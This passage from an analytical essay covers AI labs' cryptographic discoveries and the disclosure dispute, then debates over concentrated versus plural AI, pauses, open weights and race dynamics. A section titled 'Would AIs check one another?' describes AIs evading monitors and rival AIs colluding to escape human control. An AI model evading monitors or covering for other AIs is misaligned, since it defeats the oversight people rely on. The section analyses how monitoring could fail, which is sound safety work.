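The companies restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. But they defended the research, arguing that labs in other countries could make the same discoveries.

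They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when people need time to repair their systems, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography has become strong through open attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, although her argument follows long-standing practice among cryptographers.

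Buterin wanted the labs to publish their findings or at least name the affected algorithms. He criticized the official communications on the day of the government's warning, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Developers who don't know which algorithm is weak can't tell what to replace first. Naming it would also help attackers, who could direct their own models at the right problem. But it would not give them the method, and the secrecy was already weakening. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a common elliptic curve.

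Secrecy also had drawbacks. On 6 December Buterin warned that BLS12-381, a curve that protects Ethereum validators' signatures, was "no longer comfortably safe" and "maybe within nation-state reach". Torpey (2026) reports in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network’s Cryptography Is ‘No Longer Comfortably Safe’* that Buterin was relying on rumours from people who had been right before. Miers had heard the same, but third-hand.

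The same day, the Ethereum Foundation warned about another curve, BN254. The privacy service Tornado Cash uses it to check withdrawals, and within about three hours people withdrew more than 5,000 ether, worth about $7.4 million. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, complained that the warning "names no attack, no cost, no security level", though he accepted that warning users was legitimate. In October, Buterin had advised people not to rush to move their money between wallets. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, he still thinks AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, but that some will need longer keys, which would make them slower.

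The case for naming the algorithms is stronger than for publishing everything. A full description might have let thieves attack systems that nobody had yet replaced. Withholding the names gave less protection, and it left the developers of public networks to act on rumors while the labs could plan their own repairs with full knowledge.

An episode from the week before shows how easily a partial secret can get out. On 29 November, Charles Hoskinson, founder of the Cardano blockchain, posted a digital fingerprint of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper, which he said he knew of from a briefing. He had not mixed in a secret random number, so anyone could test guesses against the fingerprint, and somebody had worked out the title by the next morning.

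The warnings also affect tools for checking AI. Two earlier systems for proving that a given language model produced an answer, zkLLM and zkGPT, use arithmetic tied to the elliptic curves BLS12-381 or BN254. If an attacker could break the curve behind a proof system, a dishonest provider might be able to forge a proof that any model had given any answer. Sable and FlashProve instead build their commitments from hash functions, which produce the fingerprints that blockchains use to link their blocks. Ethereum's developers now plan to move to hash-based cryptography too.

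### Can defence keep up?

Defenders were fortunate this time because the companies that found the weaknesses told the government instead of exploiting them, and because cryptographers had replacements ready after years of preparing for quantum computers. This fits Buterin's argument that people can use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

However, fixing cryptographic weaknesses takes much longer than finding them. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and control their own systems, yet they don't expect to finish replacing the cryptography until the first half of 2027. Ethereum's developers reworked their plans in five weeks but still have to build the new system and get thousands of independent operators to adopt it. Nine Bitcoin developers have promised only to draft proposals by the end of January 2027. Owners would then have to move their coins to the new kind of signature, which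 people who have lost their keys can't do. No upgrade protects messages that a spy has already copied and can decrypt later.

The next system found to be weak may also be harder to replace. Hash functions work well for signatures, but they aren't enough for two strangers to start a private conversation. The main post-quantum standard for that relies on the structured lattices that Anthropic's models have begun to attack. CIRG therefore recommends combining systems built on different kinds of mathematics and developing more alternatives now. It also asks AI labs to share which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts, so that developers know which systems to adopt next.

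## Should advanced AI be held by few or by many?

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much to disclose publicly about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, saw some advantage in that. In *AI #197*, he warned that some of AI's new abilities could be terrifying, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead (Mowshowitz, 2026). Buterin wanted the labs to publish more. In November, however, he and Mowshowitz had taken the same side in a larger dispute over whether careful companies should race to build dangerous AI before less careful ones do.

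### What each side fears most

People who argue about who should hold advanced AI often have different disasters in mind. An AI could escape human control and pursue goals nobody gave it. Criminals or terrorists could misuse an AI that works as its makers intended. A government or company could also use AI to rule everyone else.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is most concerned about losing control of AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out its view that we should expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. It would then matter little who owned the system, because the owner would lose control of it too. Spreading the technology would still add to the danger, since more people could make the fatal mistake. MIRI wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

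Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, thinks the greatest risk is concentrated power. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues for "plural AI", meaning that many people should have capable systems. He was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and moved at three to the United States, where his father read uncensored books and only then found out how much the Egyptian government had lied. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk", so his disagreement with MIRI is at least as much about facts as about values.

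Fewer people consider misuse the main risk, but it is the most immediate reason to keep a model's weights private. Buterin takes extinction and dictatorship about equally seriously, so he is unhappy with any remedy that reduces one risk by increasing the other.

| Main fear | Who puts it first | Preferred remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | MIRI, Alexander | A worldwide halt, or for Alexander, failing that, a careful lab in the lead | Gives great power to governments or to one lab |
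| Many people misuse AI | Some supporters of limits on open weights | Closed models with safeguards | Makes users depend on a few companies |
| A few people seize power | Naam, many builders of decentralized AI | Many competing models, some with open weights | Gives criminals the same tools and makes a halt harder |

### Alexander's case for staying in the race

Around the start of November 2026, Scott Alexander published the essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a position he thinks has become too popular among people worried about AI. Under SURA, as he describes it, a safety-minded company must stop building frontier AI even if its rivals carry on, its employees should resign even if they work on safety, and a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if China doesn't.

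Alexander would much prefer Plan A, his term for any plan to pause AI development worldwide, but he doubts it will happen. The fallback is Plan C, in which safety-minded labs build a lead and then use it to make their AI safe before rivals catch up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks Plan C accounts for a large share of humanity's chances of survival. If the most worried people leave the labs, less worried people will be in charge when Plan C is needed.

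How strong this argument is depends on how well Plan C would work. Suppose a worldwide pause always succeeds if it happens. Then

chance of survival = chance of a pause + (chance of no pause × chance that Plan C works)

Suppose also that a pause has a 20% chance, and that Plan C has a 40% chance of working if the worried people stay at the labs but only 10% if they leave. By staying, they give humanity a 52% chance. Leaving would do as well only if it raised the chance of a pause from 20% to 47%. But if Plan C has only a 15% chance even with their help, humanity's chance if they stay falls to 32%, and raising the chance of a pause to just over 24% would justify leaving. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race should be much more willing to quit.

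Experts disagree sharply on that question. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the alignment organization Resolution. Yudkowsky said he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence, according to a *Transcript* by gustaf (2026). Irving, who had worked at several labs and at the UK AI Security Institute, raised his hand high to signal strong disagreement.

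Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, took Alexander's side. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argues that safety takes money and time because a lab has to monitor its models during training and sometimes delay. It can do this only if it has some market power and a lead over its competitors, so a pause by the leading labs would leave riskier companies in front. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

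### Other safety people disagree

Irving is optimistic about alignment, but that didn't lead him to Alexander's conclusion. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) complains that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause and admitted this deep in his own essay. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped training more capable models. It keeps its staff but moves them to alignment research and product improvements. If no other lab follows, it resumes training. The lab would risk losing some of its lead, but it would still be able to compete.

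Irving doubts that it is easier for a lab to promise to pause once its rivals do than to pause alone. The promise requires the lab to decide whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. A lab that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and negotiate a common definition later.

Mowshowitz starts from the simpler rule that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He agrees that Plan A probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but he doesn't find it obvious that each person or group should. He argues that every careful person leaving the labs at once could ruin Plan C, but a few more leaving now might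 alarm the public and politicians enough to help both plans. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to do more good than harm, though he isn't sure.

The safety community therefore doesn't divide neatly into people who want to race and people who want to stop. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls that division counterproductive and prioritizes an international agreement to end the race. Alexander also wants such an agreement, but he and his critics disagree about what a lab or an employee should do while there isn't one.

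### Buterin's objection

Buterin joined the dispute on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He writes that Alexander has been one of his five greatest heroes since Buterin was a teenager, and accuses him of abandoning the principles that made him one. Buterin says he has medium confidence in the whole argument, and thinks anyone more confident than that about the future of AI is "totally crazy".

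In an earlier essay, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin takes from this a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A plan to win the AI race fails this test because an American lab, a Chinese lab and an army could each decide that AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that they must therefore build it first.

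This can end badly even if everyone is honest. Buterin cites a Chinese podcast about a bitter fight among Bitcoin's supporters over how much data each block should hold. The presenters described two sincere ideals that could not both win. Buterin suspects that most human conflicts are like that, so people who show their opponents no mercy will often destroy something as worthwhile as their own cause. He thinks AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" politics, which tries to find rules that everyone can live under, to "small-coalition" politics, which tries to get the right group into power. He compares Plan C with a nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur, and finds Plan C far wiser in tone but almost the same in substance.

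Buterin also doubts that Plan C would work. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), it assumes that a lab can align a very powerful system, separate that system's abilities from its safety, and keep control of it during a race. If several labs tried it, each would treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. Plans to share the profits afterwards mostly concern citizens of the lab's own country, and EconoTimes reports his complaint that most people elsewhere would have no legally binding claim.

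Alexander replied that he supported bargaining. His first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He objected only to asking the better side to surrender if both options failed. He wrote that he hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would also like a world without nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

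Ben Pace, a writer on LessWrong, offers different comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too.

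Each set of comparisons assumes part of the answer. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger the whole world, whereas a careful lab that won the race could still kill everyone if its alignment work failed. Pace's Mexican government can arrest both groups, but nobody has that authority over the world's AI labs. Alexander is right that one lab's departure doesn't remove the danger. Buterin's rule shows that everybody would be worse off if everybody raced, but it is less useful to someone whose rivals are already racing.

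Buterin's argument may also understate how much the labs differ. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong member, strongly criticizes Anthropic in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but still thinks its models are obviously better aligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's. Outsiders can make such comparisons, and Buterin's objection is much weaker against their judgments than against a lab that appoints itself the safe one.

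### What he would do instead

Buterin's alternative combines d/acc's defence, distributed widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage, with cryptographic checks and international oversight. He presents SURA as one option for employees who think their lab's work is too dangerous. Those who want less confrontation could move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leave the field with dignity.

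He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which different jurisdictions would physically hold different parts of a model's weights. A model needs all its weights to run, so no organization could use it alone. Splitting the weights would make the model slower. If three sites 10,000 kilometres apart each held a third of the model's layers, a signal would have to travel round all three to produce each word fragment, which takes about 0.15 seconds through optical fibre. An answer of 1,000 fragments would take at least two and a half minutes, which is slow for a chatbot but tolerable for research on a dangerous model. A harder problem is that whoever trained the model might have kept a complete copy, so the jurisdictions would have to share control from the start of training.

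Buterin is closer to MIRI and Mowshowitz than to Alexander on racing. He rejects Plan C, accepts quitting as a reasonable response, and has his own proposal for an emergency pause. But he sympathizes with open-weights labs in China and elsewhere, and has trouble taking seriously the complaint that they are "distillation attackers", meaning labs that train their models on the output of American ones. He thinks such labs reduce the advantage of closed companies and give more people the means to defend themselves, whereas someone who expects the next few generations of models to be lethal would not want anybody to publish them.

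### Open weights

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander comes surprisingly close to Buterin on this question. He compares people who own their AI to free yeomen, and people who rent it from OpenAI or Anthropic, on the company's terms, to serfs. If most work comes to depend on AI, a company that can cut off its customers will have a great deal of power.

Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic didn't sign it, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. But Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. He knows of no AI safety organization that makes opposing open weights a central part of its work, although some of these organizations' proposals would rule out open-weight models.

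The main argument against publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that discovers its closed model helping to design a virus can change the model the same day. If it had published the weights, anyone with a copy could keep using them and train away the model's safeguards. Waiting also keeps the option to publish open, since a lab can still release a private model next year.

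Alexander is still neutral. He estimates that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If labs learn to align closed models, that lead would give people time to prepare for a dangerous open model. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because he expected that anyone with a leaked algorithm could become a frontier lab. Progress turned out to take enormous computing power, so most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one.

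He also argues that people resent paying to prevent a disaster but demand action once a small one has happened. A superintelligence planning a takeover would hide until it was ready, so society has to prepare in advance. Criminals with open models, by contrast, will probably cause smaller disasters first, and governments will respond to those. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents is zero, and argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

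This depends on the warning arriving in time. Going from making terrorists twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective would take AI about nine doublings, or nine months if its contribution doubled every month. If terrorists attempted one attack every two years on average, at random times, there would be a 69% chance of no attempt in those nine months. Alexander acknowledges the problem, but he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and thinks hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments. Even after a ban, models already published would stay in circulation. His approach is reasonable if the first serious incident involves a model of modest ability, but very dangerous if it doesn't.

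Naam, who favors plural AI, thinks several competing companies with closed models are already much safer than one company, and that open weights add further protection. He also argues that no company has a natural monopoly, because customers can switch language models easily, unlike operating systems. On misuse, he replies that every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed controls could lead to totalitarian rule. His warning about the controls is fair, but it doesn't show that the damage from AI will be as limited as the damage from earlier technologies.

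### Can anyone steer it?

Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc and the chip company Extropic, has a more basic objection to all these plans. Supporters of e/acc think that competition drives technology forward and that attempts to direct it mainly give power to whoever directs it. In April 2026, he and Buterin debated whether people can or should steer AI progress on Andreessen Horowitz's crypto podcast. They also discussed concentrated power and who benefits from open source, according to Society Speaks' *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

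Both men are wary of centralized control and see value in open source. But d/acc only makes sense if people can choose some technologies over others. Buterin has some historical support. Governments phased out leaded petrol, and many banned asbestos and most uses of the pesticide DDT, although profitable industries depended on them. These are rather easy cases, because manufacturers could find substitutes and no country expected to lose a war by giving them up. AI offers a military advantage, so Verdon's pessimism about restraint is more plausible for AI than for petrol.

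A government that couldn't halt AI could still influence its direction by paying for defensive software, or by requiring safety tests that make one kind of product cheaper to sell than another. Competition makes this harder but not impossible, because people set the rules that companies compete under.

### Attack and defence

Whether wide access makes people safer depends a good deal on how much AI helps attackers compared with defenders. Naam argues that broad access is the best way to help defenders secure their own websites. This is most convincing for software whose owner can repair it quickly. A small business that can use the same model as an attacker can look for security flaws first.

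A six-month warning is valuable, but it isn't always long enough, because repairs such as replacing weak cryptography are often slow. An open model six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic might find the same weaknesses at about the time the two companies finished their own repairs, while other organizations were still working on theirs.

Attackers have a greater advantage in biology. A terrorist needs only one working weapon, while a defender has to make vaccines and get them to millions of people. Giving everyone tools to detect outbreaks would help, but there is much less reason to give everyone tools to design a virus. An AI model may be able to do both, and someone who publishes its weights can't release only the defensive abilities.

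### Would AIs check one another?

Naam would like developers to use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Decker also relies on AI monitors. He fears an AI that behaves like a cancer and evades the monitors long enough to release a biological weapon or trick governments into a nuclear war.

Using several monitors helps most when they fail independently. If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous action in a thousand will get past all three. If they all have the same blind spots, one in ten will get past, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Models that learned from similar text, or from one another's answers, may well share blind spots.

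Rival AIs might also cooperate. Two AIs that would both gain from escaping human control would have a reason to cover for each other, and adding more AIs wouldn't remove that reason. Using models from rival companies might make such cooperation harder, but competition between companies doesn't guarantee that their models will act as rivals. Anyone who relies on rival AIs as a safeguard should first test whether they report each other.

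### Trusting states

Governments would have to enforce a halt, and some people fear that more than the AI. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a global government strong enough to impose a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Naam's family history makes this worry personal. He cites Séb Krier's observation that people from totalitarian countries tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power.

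Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, thinks people exaggerate the danger of stopping AI too much. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that a society that had stopped AI would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares refusing to stop AI for fear of never restarting it to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again. This is a good answer to people who worry about lost progress, but it doesn't fully answer those who worry about dictatorship, since a dictator might have his own reasons for keeping the controls.

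Much depends on how intrusive the enforcement is. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a proposal from a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models. New chips that can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones would gradually replace the old stock. The group concludes that the pause could last at least a decade if world leaders wanted one and could be confident of detecting cheats.

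Inspectors would have less to watch under this plan, because even a stolen chip would be of little use for training. People could also keep using AI, which many couldn't do during Buterin's soft pause. But whoever chooses the "approved models" would have a good deal of power. A government could refuse to approve a model that criticized it. The plan would therefore still need something like Buterin's several independent signers to keep one state from deciding what everybody's AI may say.

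The group also assumes that leaders already want to pause if others do. This sets aside the hardest political problem, but it is useful because, if a pause is technically possible, negotiators can test the claim that "China would cheat."

### Does a small lead grow?

Plan C depends on a careful lab getting far enough ahead to have time for safety work, whereas Naam's case for plural AI depends on the followers staying close enough to keep the leader in check.

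Suppose one lab's AI has an ability of 1.1 and another's has 1.0, and let x be either one's ability. If AI doesn't help with its own development, x might grow at a constant rate. If each system improves in proportion to its ability, the growth rate is x, which gives exponential growth. If better systems also get better at making improvements, the rate might be x².

| Growth rate of x | Ratio at the start | Ratio at time 0.8 | Ratio at time 0.9 |
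|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| x | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| x² | 1.1 | 1.8 | 11 |

In the last case, an ability that starts at x₀ reaches

x = x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀ × t)

at time t. At time 0.8 the leader has reached 9.2 and the follower 5. At time 0.9 the leader is at 110 and the follower at 10. Just after that, at about 0.91, the formula gives the leader infinite ability. No real lab could reach that, because it would run out of chips, electricity or useful experiments first. But a lead that had looked trivial for most of the race would have become overwhelming near the end.

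The lead in time, however, stays constant throughout the race. The follower reaches any given level about 0.09 time units after the leader under the x² rule, and about 0.1 after under exponential growth. So Alexander's observation that open models have stayed about six months behind is compatible with both rules. It doesn't show that a six-month lead will always matter as little as it does today.

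Real followers also hire the leader's staff, read its papers and train on its models' answers, all of which help them catch up. A leader can slow this down by keeping its best models for internal use. Comparisons of public models will then understate its lead, so people outside the labs have a reason to want to know what the labs have not released.

Plan C depends on the lab's lead in time. A lab that stops to work on safety has only until its nearest rival reaches the same point, however large its lead in ability looked when it stopped. CA23 thinks that Anthropic is in effect following such a plan and, on present evidence, will have less than a month for that work. Hardly anyone would choose to have so little time to solve alignment. To get more, the lab would need its closest rivals to pause too, which is Alexander's second choice. After years of competing with them, it would have to persuade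 them that it was not just protecting its lead.
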